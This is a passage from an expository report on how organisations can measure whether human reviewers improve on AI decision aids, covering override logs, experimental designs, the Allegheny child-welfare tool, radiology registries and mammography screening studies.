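Identical cases are also hard to find when inputs are large or continuous. No two X-rays, for example, are identical. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead used groups of cases that are "algorithmically indistinguishable", meaning that no algorithm in a chosen set is much help in predicting the outcome within the group. They studied 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But in 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, all eight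 algorithms reported a collapse. Of the patients in this group who didn't have one, the radiologists cleared between 19% and 48%.

But the radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases in that group. They count as better because the researchers measured performance by correlation with the truth, and giving the same answer every time scores zero. The "truth" was a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured human readers. Still, the result shows hospitals a specific group of scans where a second look might be worthwhile, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

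### Comparing individual reviewers

The override formula also works for a single reviewer, but the samples are much smaller. Suppose a loan officer was right in 8 of 12 overrides with known outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the officer's true success rate runs from about 35% to 90%, so the overrides could easily be doing harm. If the true rate is two thirds, the bank needs about 70 overrides with known outcomes for an 80% chance of showing that the officer beats a coin toss. At the rates in the loan example, an officer would have to handle nearly 900 applications to reach that number.

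Even the figures for the whole bank depend partly on luck. The officers were right in 64 of the 80 overrides whose outcomes the bank could see. In another year, equally good officers might easily be right in 57 or 71, which would move the bottom of the range from 8 to −6 or +22. The worst-case bounds allow for unseen outcomes but not for this variation, so a bank that wants to predict next year's performance has to allow for both.

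Luck will also make some good reviewers look bad. Among 40 equally skilled officers, a test at the usual 5% level would single out about two. Differences in caseload can do the same. An officer who handles self-employed applicants, whose income the AI may estimate poorly, gets more chances to make good overrides than one who handles salaried applicants. Assigning applications at random would deal with the caseload problem, and comparing officers at the same branch would reduce it.

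Selective labels make the comparison unfair in a more predictable way, because a bank sees defaults only on the loans it approves. An officer who overrides the AI only to refuse loans will never have a mistake on record, while every default counts against an officer who overrides only to approve them. Ranking officers by the defaults among their overrides would therefore encourage them to refuse loans.

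### Choosing which cases a person should review

Most organisations would like to send people only the cases where they improve on the AI. A log can help identify those cases if it contains enough outcomes for each type. In the loan example, the log has better evidence about approvals against the AI's advice than about refusals against it. Those approvals lost the bank the equivalent of the profit on 16 loans, so it might consider letting the AI's refusals stand. It should probably look further first, because three fewer defaults would have turned the loss into a small profit, and the officers may have done well with some types of applicant and badly with others.

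Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a cautious rule for this choice. The person's decision stands unless the case is of a type where the AI would do better even under the least favourable assumptions about the unseen outcomes. The rule is sensible where mistakes are serious, but it favours the existing reviewers, because when their refusals leave most outcomes unseen, the AI can rarely be shown to do better.

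Dividing cases into types soon leaves too few of each type to analyze reliably. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the emergency-room data and found that 2,893 patients formed 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups contained only a handful of people, so the researchers couldn't tell for which patients the doctors added something, though they clearly did on average.

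They therefore merged the patients into seven larger groups, within which a decision tree at most three questions deep could find little further difference in risk. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. Adding them to the algorithm's predictions reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 patients held back for checking, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

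For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide, which gives 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues highlight two:

| Policy | Decisions automated | Patients in danger who were admitted | Other patients admitted unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically admit the highest-risk group; doctors decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide only in the group where they add most | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

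The cautious policy does exactly as well as doctors did alone, because doctors already admitted everyone in the highest-risk group. The other policy would avoid many unnecessary admissions and free up a lot of doctors' time, but it falls short of the 99% set by guidelines for patients in danger. Its results may also look slightly better than they should, since the researchers used the same 724 patients to screen the policies and to report results.

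Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, address a related problem: how to divide a fixed budget of human checks between many tasks. Their starting point is a rule from survey sampling. For task *k*,

$$\text{number of checks}\propto\sqrt{\frac{w_k A_k}{c_k}}$$

where *w* is the task's importance, *c* the cost of one check, and *A* the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. Nobody knows *A* at the start, so their method estimates it from pairs of human and AI answers as they come in, and directs the next check to wherever it seems likely to help most.

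They tried it on a survey in which an AI had predicted how each of more than 2,000 people would answer 68 questions. *A* was about ten times larger for the hardest question than for the easiest, so with equal importance and cost the hardest would get about three times as many checks. The method needed up to 4.5% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy, and up to 22.7% fewer in simulated data. The gain on the survey is modest, though it would presumably be larger for a firm whose tasks differ more in importance or cost.

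This method estimates averages, such as the share of customers who dislike a product, so it could help an insurer decide which category of claims to audit more heavily but not whether a particular claim needs a second look. It also treats the human answer as correct, which is reasonable when the question is what people think but much less so when a loan officer is predicting a default. If an organisation used ordinary override logs as its data, anchoring would also skew the results. Reviewers who defer to the AI leave little variation in the logs, so the method would assign fewer checks to those cases.

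## How can one learn what the reviewer would have decided without the AI?

A bank can run its AI on last year's applications to see what the AI would have recommended, but it can't do the same with its loan officers. In D'Amour's terms, human decisions can't be "backtested".

Suppose the doctors at each of two hospitals agree with 90 of their AI's 100 flags. At the first hospital, they would have flagged all 90 cases without the AI, while at the second they would have flagged 60 and agreed with the other 30 only because the AI had flagged them. The two hospitals' logs are identical, and linking them to outcomes doesn't reveal the difference. If 80 of the 90 flags turn out to be right, we learn that the doctors and the AI were both right 80 times, but not how many of those cases the doctors would have missed on their own.

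Overrides have the same problem. If a doctor would have prescribed 50 units of a drug but settles on 60 after seeing the AI recommend 70, the doctor has overridden the AI but has also moved halfway towards its recommendation.

To find out what reviewers would decide alone, an organisation has to ask them before they see the advice, or find cases where something other than the reviewer's choice determined whether the advice appeared. Comparing cases where reviewers opened the advice with cases where they didn't can mislead. Reviewers probably open it when a case is hard, so the advice could look harmful even if it helped.

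### Asking for a first judgment

The most direct method is to record and lock the reviewer's initial decision, then show the AI's recommendation and record the final decision. No other method gives both decisions from the same reviewer on the same case.

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* used this approach for radiation doses. Nine evaluators each judged eight lung-cancer patients, and eight evaluators each judged nine liver-cancer patients, first without an AI's advice and then with it. Most statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two sets of doses, yet the evaluators changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer. Increases and decreases presumably cancelled out in part, so someone comparing only the averages might have concluded that the AI had little influence.

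Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who look at the same patient twice sometimes change their minds. A hospital can check this by randomly choosing some cases in which the second screen asks the doctor to reconsider but shows no recommendation. If doctors change 20% of their decisions in those cases and 50% when they see the AI's advice, the advice accounts for about 30 of the 50 percentage points.

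Asking for a first judgment can also change the final one, since a doctor who has committed to an answer may defend it. In a 2022 reanalysis of their Allegheny study, De-Arteaga and colleagues note mixed results from experiments that asked for a first judgment to keep people from relying too much or too little on AI. If a hospital normally displays the AI's flag straight away, asking for a first judgment would therefore measure a different way of working from its usual one.

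An organization could require reviewers to record a first judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation in a random tenth of cases, then compare the final decisions with those in the rest. Using only a tenth of cases would also limit the main drawback, the extra time. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day and spends an extra minute on each loses an hour.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

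The Dane County bail trial hid the recommendation from the judge in some cases. Those cases show how the judge decides on average without it, but not what the judge would have decided in any particular case where it appeared.

Ben-Michael and colleagues work out exactly what such a trial can measure. Their paper, in the version that *PNAS* published in September 2025, uses four letters. For a bank, they mean:

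- *A* is the AI's recommendation: 1 to refuse the loan, 0 to approve it.
- *Z* is the display status: 1 if the officer saw the recommendation, 0 if the bank hid it.
- *D* is the officer's decision: 1 to refuse, 0 to approve. *D*(1) is what the officer would decide with the advice and *D*(0) what the same officer would decide without it. Only one of the two ever happens.
- *Y* is the outcome: 1 for a default, 0 for repayment. *Y*(0) is what would happen if the bank made the loan, so the zero here refers to the decision and not to the display.

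The method rests on three assumptions. First, showing the advice must affect the outcome only through the officer's decision. This fails if the officer tells a borrower that the computer expects a default and the borrower tries harder to repay. Second, among applications with the same recorded details, whether the advice is shown must be unrelated to the AI's recommendation, to what the officer would decide and to whether the applicant would repay. Using a coin toss to choose when to show the advice guarantees this, unless officers can switch hidden advice back on. Third, for every kind of application, there must be some chance that the advice is shown and some chance that it is hidden, so the bank can't always show it on large loans.

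The notation also requires that displaying advice in one case not affect decisions in another, which is harder to guarantee. An officer who sees the AI's advice on half the applications may learn its patterns and apply them to the other half. Decisions on that other half would then no longer be unaided, and the advice would seem to matter less than it does. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more credible, but a judge could still learn the tool's general patterns. A bank could instead hide the advice from whole branches, though it would need many branches.

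### Why the difference can be measured when the error rates can't

In the previous section's invented bank, officers saw the AI's advice on 1,000 applications and approved 740, of which 669 repaid and 71 defaulted. Suppose the bank hides the advice for another 1,000 applications chosen at random from the same pool. The officers approve 720, of which 640 repay and 80 default.

The bank counted 71 wrong approvals with the advice and 80 without. It can't count the wrong refusals, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. But the two groups were formed at random, so they should contain about the same number of good borrowers.

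| Good borrowers in each 1,000 (unknown) | Errors with the advice | Errors without the advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 71 + 31 = 102 | 80 + 60 = 140 | −38 |
| 800 | 71 + 131 = 202 | 80 + 160 = 240 | −38 |
| 900 | 71 + 231 = 302 | 80 + 260 = 340 | −38 |

The error rate could be almost anything, but the difference is 38 in every row. If the officers approve 29 more good borrowers with the advice, they must refuse 29 fewer. In general, let *R* be the average cost of errors, with a default costing 1 and the refusal of a good borrower costing *ℓ*. Then, when chance alone decides the display,

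$$\begin{aligned}R_{\text{human+AI}}-R_{\text{human}}={}&\Pr(Y{=}1,D{=}0\mid Z{=}1)-\Pr(Y{=}1,D{=}0\mid Z{=}0)\\&-\ell\,\big[\Pr(Y{=}0,D{=}0\mid Z{=}1)-\Pr(Y{=}0,D{=}0\mid Z{=}0)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the change in defaults and the second is the change in good loans. With equal costs, the bank gets (0.071 − 0.080) − (0.669 − 0.640) = −0.038. (Readers who follow the proof in *PNAS* will find a reversed sign in the line just before the theorem. The theorem is right, and the Ben-Michael and colleagues preprint of October 2024 has the line correct.)

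The formula doesn't include *A*, so a bank that only wants to know whether the advice helps its officers doesn't need to save the recommendations. It needs only to record where the advice appeared, how many loans were approved in each group, and how many of those defaulted.

The bank needs a lot of cases. With 1,000 applications in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 93 fewer errors per 1,000 to 17 more, so the apparent improvement could be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 38 errors per 1,000, the bank would need about 4,300 applications in each group.

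The same method doesn't work for AI-alone, because there is no group in which the AI decides. The bank knows that the two groups contain the same number of good borrowers, but it can't tell how many of the 40 applicants whom the officers refused against the AI's advice were good borrowers. It can therefore only estimate a range, as in the previous section, though combining the two groups can narrow it.

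Hiding the AI's advice from reviewers raises an ethical problem if the advice is good. Doing so is easier to defend before anyone knows whether the advice helps than after a hospital has come to depend on it.

### Running the AI silently

When the AI runs in silent mode, staff make every final decision without its advice. Once the outcomes are known, the organisation can compare its staff with the AI. If some outcomes are missing, the comparison again gives a range. But the organisation learns nothing about how staff would respond to the advice.

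The main drawback of silent mode is delay, but it can also leave a hospital storing a correct warning about a patient whose illness nobody has noticed. If someone checks the most alarming scores and calls the ward, those patients' treatment no longer shows what the staff would have done alone. The hospital should decide in advance who checks the scores and when, and mark those cases in the log.

Running the AI on old cases is cheaper and involves no such dilemma, because the decisions have already taken effect. But the University of Michigan's infection model showed that scores recomputed later can differ from the ones a live system would have produced. Old cases may also differ from new ones.

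### Strict and lenient reviewers

The previous section used differences between strict and lenient loan officers to narrow a range. Those differences give a single number if chance decides who gets which case and we make a stronger assumption, that the strict officer approves only people the lenient one would also approve. Suppose the lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants and 9 of the 90 default, while the strict officer approves 80 of a similar 100 and 5 of the 80 default. The ten extra loans produced four extra defaults, so applicants on whom the two officers disagree default about 40% of the time. The calculation fails if each officer would approve some people the other would refuse, for example because one worries about debt and the other about job history.

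Ben-Michael and colleagues cite several studies that use differences in strictness between officers to compare algorithms with human decision-makers. The method is inexpensive because it uses ordinary records. But if both officers saw the AI's advice, comparing them doesn't show what either would have decided without it. If only one saw it, the comparison would mix the AI's effect with every other difference between the two. In Allegheny County, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners persistently sent reports for investigation at higher rates, so comparing strict and lenient screeners there would partly mean comparing experienced staff with newer ones.

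### Cut-offs and staggered rollouts

Many systems display a warning only above a certain score. If the cut-off is 0.50, scans scored 0.49 and 0.51 should be nearly alike, but the doctor sees a warning only on the second. A jump in the doctors' decisions at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the warning. To make this comparison, the hospital has to save all the raw scores, including those that triggered no warning. If doctors know that the software checks every scan, the absence of a warning may reassure them, so their decisions on scans below the cut-off aren't quite unaided.

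The method doesn't suit Allegheny's tool, even though the tool has a clear cut-off for its "mandatory" flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the tool's inputs are discrete, so its scores jump instead of varying smoothly. Families just above and just below the cut-off may therefore differ in important ways.

Even where the method works, the result applies only near the cut-off. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of discussions among caseworkers and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An agency that measured the effect at a mid-range cut-off could easily and wrongly conclude that scores don't matter.

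A staggered rollout, like the one in the hiring study, takes little extra effort because many organisations introduce software in stages anyway. It gives a fair comparison only if the places with the AI and those still waiting for it would otherwise have changed in the same way. Choosing the order at random makes that assumption much safer.

If every office starts using the AI on the same day, only a before-and-after comparison is possible, and it also captures the effects of anything else that changed around that time. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports smaller racial differences after the introduction of the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes", which leaves open how much the scores themselves contributed.

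### Planted errors

An organisation can also insert a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Someone has to stop the uncaught ones before they do harm, so using closed cases with known answers is safer.

The share of AI errors that reviewers catch isn't enough to show how the AI affected their decisions. Suppose 30% of doctors accept an AI's false "no bleed" result. If 20% would have missed the bleed without advice, the AI caused only 10 percentage points of the misses. The test therefore needs a second group of doctors who see the same scans without a recommendation.

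Planted errors may also be too easy to catch. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* criticises the many laboratory studies that simulate an AI with a preset accuracy, because a real AI's answers correlate to some degree with people's. A real system is likely to go wrong on some of the same blurry scans that confuse doctors, while a randomly planted error may land on a scan that any doctor can read. It would be better to reuse the AI's real mistakes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI advice to judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) raise the related problem that experiments make the task comparable for people and algorithms but simplify the information a real judge would have.

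Reviewers who know about the test may become more suspicious than usual, so it can end up measuring how they behave when they expect to be tested.

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it ethically unfeasible to run a randomized field trial of wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline. A technical fault in Allegheny County accidentally produced something similar to such a trial.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

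The researchers had the displayed and recalculated scores, each worker's decision and, for investigated reports, whether the family then received services. The 2022 reanalysis covers 10,946 reports from the first 17 months after the tool's launch in August 2016, and 12,680 from the 19 months before the launch. It leaves out reports that the law required workers to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

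The 2020 study found a lower investigation rate for wrongly flagged reports (57%) than for all flagged reports (66%), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the reanalysis counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 70%.

The reanalysis also suggests that the wrong flags influenced some workers. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged reports as for comparable reports without the flag, and the investigations of the flagged reports led to services less often. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The two studies are compatible. Workers may have resisted wrong flags more than correct ones and still investigated more of these families than they would have without a flag.

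The evidence is much better for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have picked the right ones, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. When a report should have had a flag, workers investigated it about as often whether or not the flag appeared.

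Reports with the same displayed score had different investigation rates, so the workers weren't simply following the score. This doesn't show what they would have decided without a score, because they saw one in every case studied.

The fault also wasn't random, since the researchers could partly predict from a case's details whether its score would be wrong. Replacing a family's history with zeros matters most for families with a long history, which are presumably the ones a worker would want to investigate anyway. Workers could also look up the correct history, which gave them a clue that reviewers lack when a model produces a wrong result from correct data.

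In these studies, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have computed, whether or not it was right about the child. A few recalculated scores may also have drawn on later information, because the county's data about the adults in a case could change after the call. The researchers think this had little effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar accident in Maryland, where people made arithmetic mistakes when calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow mistaken recommendations that were too lenient towards violent offenders, but to discount those that were too harsh. In Allegheny, staff corrected underestimates most reliably. Reviewers may be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other, and the direction seems to depend on the job.

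### Later studies of the tool

Staff made the decisions before the launch without the tool, though about different families. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the model on those older reports and compared investigation rates before and after the launch. The rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that the model would flag, and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. Rates in 2015 and in the first seven months of 2016 had been similar, which makes it more likely that the tool caused the shift. The share of investigations that led to services rose from 14% to 17%.

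Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found no increase in consistency between screeners. The analysis covered the 11 screeners who had handled many reports both before and after the tool's launch.

Studies of the tool's effect on racial disparities seem to disagree. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of others before the launch, and 62% and 53% after it, so the gap stayed at 9 percentage points. If the tool alone had chosen the same number of reports to investigate, the gap would have been 15 points. But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, conclude that the tool reduced disparities both in investigations and in removals of children from their homes. Their analysis of errors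 suggests that it did this while improving the welfare of both Black and white children.

The studies' findings may differ partly because they emphasise different families. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the gap in investigation rates shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues' estimate for reports the model would flag also suggests a smaller gap, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive.

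Allegheny County's 2023 evaluation also cites a randomized trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, and describes the findings on racial disparities across these studies as strikingly aligned. The Colorado trial shows that child-protection agencies can run randomized trials of risk scores, even if deliberately giving staff wrong scores would be unacceptable.

### Matching the question to the design

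The table gives the least demanding design that can answer each question, and what one has to believe to accept its answer.

| Question | Weakest design that can answer it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| How often do reviewers depart from advice they saw? | Paired record with display status | Accurate logging |
| Were the final decisions better than following the AI every time? | Paired record linked to outcomes | Outcomes depend only on the decision; missing ones leave a range |
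| Is the AI more accurate than reviewers working alone? | Silent mode, linked to outcomes | Nobody acts on the hidden output; missing outcomes leave a range |
| Did the advice change this particular decision? | Locked first judgment | The reviewer took the first look seriously and wouldn't have changed the answer anyway |
| Does showing the advice improve decisions on average? | Staggered rollout | The sites would otherwise have changed alike; hiding the advice at random removes this assumption |
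| Does a warning change decisions in borderline cases? | Raw scores on both sides of a cut-off | Cases just above and just below it are alike |
| Would applicants whom only the strict reviewers refuse have repaid? | Chance assignment to strict and lenient reviewers | Strict reviewers approve only people whom lenient ones would also approve |
| Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations? | Planted errors in closed cases | The planted errors resemble real ones, and reviewers behave as usual |

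## Do radiology and cancer screening keep the AI's reading beside the doctor's?

American radiologists have a national registry that compares AI results with the reports doctors sign. It doesn't record what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's result, and the profession's guidance doesn't call for hospitals to record that either. A few large studies of chest X-rays and breast screening recorded the doctor's initial opinion, at least in part.

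### Where the output goes

A triage tool moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's worklist, a detection tool marks a suspicious spot on the image, and a measuring tool returns a number, such as a child's bone age. The hospital can send the result to its image archive, its reporting software or the patient's record. If it shows the result only on the worklist, the result may leave no trace once the radiologist has opened the scan.

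The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, non-binding guidance that the College's council approved in 2026, leaves retention and deletion to local policy. It advises against permanently storing an AI output unless a physician has incorporated it into the usual reporting process. This keeps unreviewed findings out of the patient's record, where another doctor might act on them, and some hospitals will also have malpractice suits in mind. But radiologists are least likely to incorporate outputs they ignored or rejected, so a hospital that followed this advice and did nothing else would tend to lose the AI outputs that its radiologists overrode.

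As a partial remedy, the guidance asks practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI's output and whether they agreed with it. One sentence in the report, such as "AI flagged a bleed, not confirmed on review", would record the override with almost no extra work. The guidance also says that practices "should" check that the AI performs as expected, but only that they "may" track how often radiologists override it.

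Even a hospital that wants the full record may struggle to assemble it. In a February 2026 letter to the US health department, the American College of Radiology complained that AI tools connect poorly with image archives and patient records, which makes monitoring "cumbersome and costly". The College asked for a standard way to exchange AI outputs and version numbers.

### The Assess-AI registry

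The College's registry, Assess-AI, gets around some of these problems by collecting the pieces separately. It works like this:

1. The hospital installs software that gathers four kinds of data: details of the scan and scanner, the AI's result, the patient's demographics, and the text of the radiologist's report. The hospital strips out identifying information, except the date of the scan, before sending anything.
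2. The College attaches a question to each report and sends both to a commercial language model. For a head scan, the question is whether the radiologist reports a bleed, and the model answers "positive" or "negative".
3. The registry compares that answer with the AI's result. If the two match, the case is concordant.
4. Every month, the hospital can see its concordance rate next to the national rate for the same use.
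5. If a case is discordant, staff can re-identify it on their own system and look at the scan, the report and the AI's output together.

*Assess-AI FAQs*, from the American College of Radiology, describes the first three steps. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes the monthly comparison, and *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes the local review. The College's announcement of a 2026 journal article on the registry's design listed twelve uses, including for bleeding in the brain, clots in the lungs and neck fractures.

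The College calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. Even a small error rate matters. If the AI and the radiologist really disagreed on 2% of scans and the language model misread 2% of reports, about half of the apparent disagreements would be misreadings. Local review can find and remove these, and using several language models may reduce them. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used several models to read reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*.

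Concordance is good for noticing change, even when a hospital doesn't know who was right in each case. Coombs and colleagues give the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers one AI model's concordance rate. A hospital that filters its results by scanner and software version can spot the cause and raise it with the vendor.

### What agreement leaves out

Concordance, the rate at which the AI and the radiologist agree, is a poor measure of accuracy when most scans are normal. In one health system, an AI and its radiologists agreed on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans for lung clots, according to the respiratory-care magazine RT, yet the AI missed 15% of the confirmed cases. Agreement was still high because most of the scans showed no clot. If one head scan in 20 shows a bleed, software that never flags anything will agree with a perfect radiologist 95% of the time.

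A more basic problem is that the registry treats the radiologist's report as the truth. The table shows how it would count five kinds of head scan.

| What happened | How the registry counts it |
|---|---|
| The AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed | Agreement |
| The AI raises a false alarm and the radiologist believes it | Agreement |
| The AI flags a bleed that the radiologist would have missed | Agreement |
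| The AI raises a false alarm and the radiologist rejects it | Disagreement |
| The AI flags a real bleed and the radiologist rejects it | Disagreement |

The AI did the most good in the third row and the most harm in the second, but the registry records both the same way as an easy case. Someone who reviews only the discordant scans can tell the last two rows apart but will never see the first three. It would help to review a random sample of concordant scans as well, and to have the reviewer read each scan before seeing the AI's output, which can anchor the reviewer just as it can the first doctor.

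Follow-up would correct many of the errors that come from treating the original report as the truth. For a head scan, that could be a repeat scan or the diagnosis at discharge. For a mammogram, it means waiting to see who develops cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, but the AI was slightly worse at clearing healthy women. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and found before the next round. A registry that took the original reports as the truth would have counted nearly all of those flags as false alarms.

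Assess-AI hospitals already keep the key for re-identifying discordant cases, so they could presumably use it to attach later scans and biopsies. But follow-up doesn't solve the anchoring problem. The British comparison avoided it because the radiologists had read those mammograms without this AI. In a hospital that uses AI every day, the registry would also need to record when the radiologist saw the AI's result and what they thought beforehand, and the College's list of required data includes neither.

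### More agreement without more accuracy

An experiment with chest X-rays shows that agreement between doctor and AI can be misleading. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 227 professional radiologists to read cases from a pool of 324 past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologist saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and others read each patient first without the AI and then with it. This gave the researchers both an unaided and an aided reading from the same doctor.

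The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. The history matters because a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia a likely explanation, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had the X-ray and the patient's history, as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own moved 18% closer to them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. A hospital tracking only concordance would have seen it rise and might well have concluded that the AI was helping.

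Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing benefit to two mistakes. They describe how a radiologist combines the evidence with this equation, here in simplified notation:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI})=b\times(\text{AI's evidence})+d\times\log(\text{odds without AI})$$

The odds are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the disease, and the AI's evidence is also on a log scale. A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence perfectly with their own reading would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to that reading. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

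The second mistake is the one that can make the advice harmful. Say 10% of patients have a disease, and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. The radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and thinks the chance is 40%. If the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence of disease and may even be mildly reassuring. A radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will instead become more worried, and with the estimated weights will raise their 40% to 50%.

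The researchers sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's stated probability and the right answer (0 or 1). The average error was 0.22.

| Treating the AI's evidence as independent makes the radiologist | Share of readings | Change in error when the AI is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Move the right way, but no further than they should | 25% | −0.095 |
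| Move the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Move the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first row almost exactly offset the losses in the other two. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its advice.

This is one experiment with an old tool. The AI dates from 2019, and the radiologists had little practice with it.

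With a more accurate AI, radiologists would lose more accuracy by giving its advice too little weight. They might also learn from experience when to trust it, but this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### A second look in German breast screening

Experiments can also overstate how well a tool will work in practice. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* recounts that an older generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms did well in experiments, but in routine use led to more recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers. Records from routine screening are therefore especially valuable.

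The largest set comes from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

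The AI gave advice only when it was confident. It tagged 57% of the mammograms "normal" on the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared a "safety net" alert, which stayed hidden unless the radiologist called the mammogram normal. The alert then appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The software thus captured the radiologist's first judgment, the display of the advice and the response to it.

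| Safety-net step | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called the mammogram normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was among those recalled | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds in 48% of cases where they saw an alert. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 15% of all women recalled in the study. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts. That may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have spotted some of them without an alert.

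Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If the women with rejected alerts had cancer as often as those with accepted alerts, the radiologists would have missed about 220 cancers, though they may have missed hardly any if they chose well which alerts to reject. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

The "normal" tag left a weaker record, since radiologists could see it before they read the images. In the group read with AI, 1,905 women were recalled despite the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 recalls without cancer for each cancer found, compared with fewer than two for the safety net.

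The software also computed tags for women whose radiologists didn't use the AI, so the researchers could compare similar mammograms read with and without the tag. Radiologists who didn't use the AI found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 mammograms tagged "normal", compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The tag may have made some radiologists less watchful, but these figures rest on only 45 cancers and don't adjust for differences between the radiologists, so chance or those differences could explain the gap.

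Those hidden results were also needed to correct for a difference between the two groups. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI's viewing software, and some used it for the "normal" cases and switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had a better zoom function and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. As a result, the group without AI contained more of the difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag.

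| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before the adjustment, the AI seems to cause many extra recalls. After it, the AI finds 18% more cancers with about the same number of recalls. To make this correction, the researchers needed the AI's output even from exams where no radiologist saw it. The result still depends on the assumption that, for the same pair of radiologists and the same tag, the choice of software was unrelated to how suspicious the images looked.

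### Two Swedish designs

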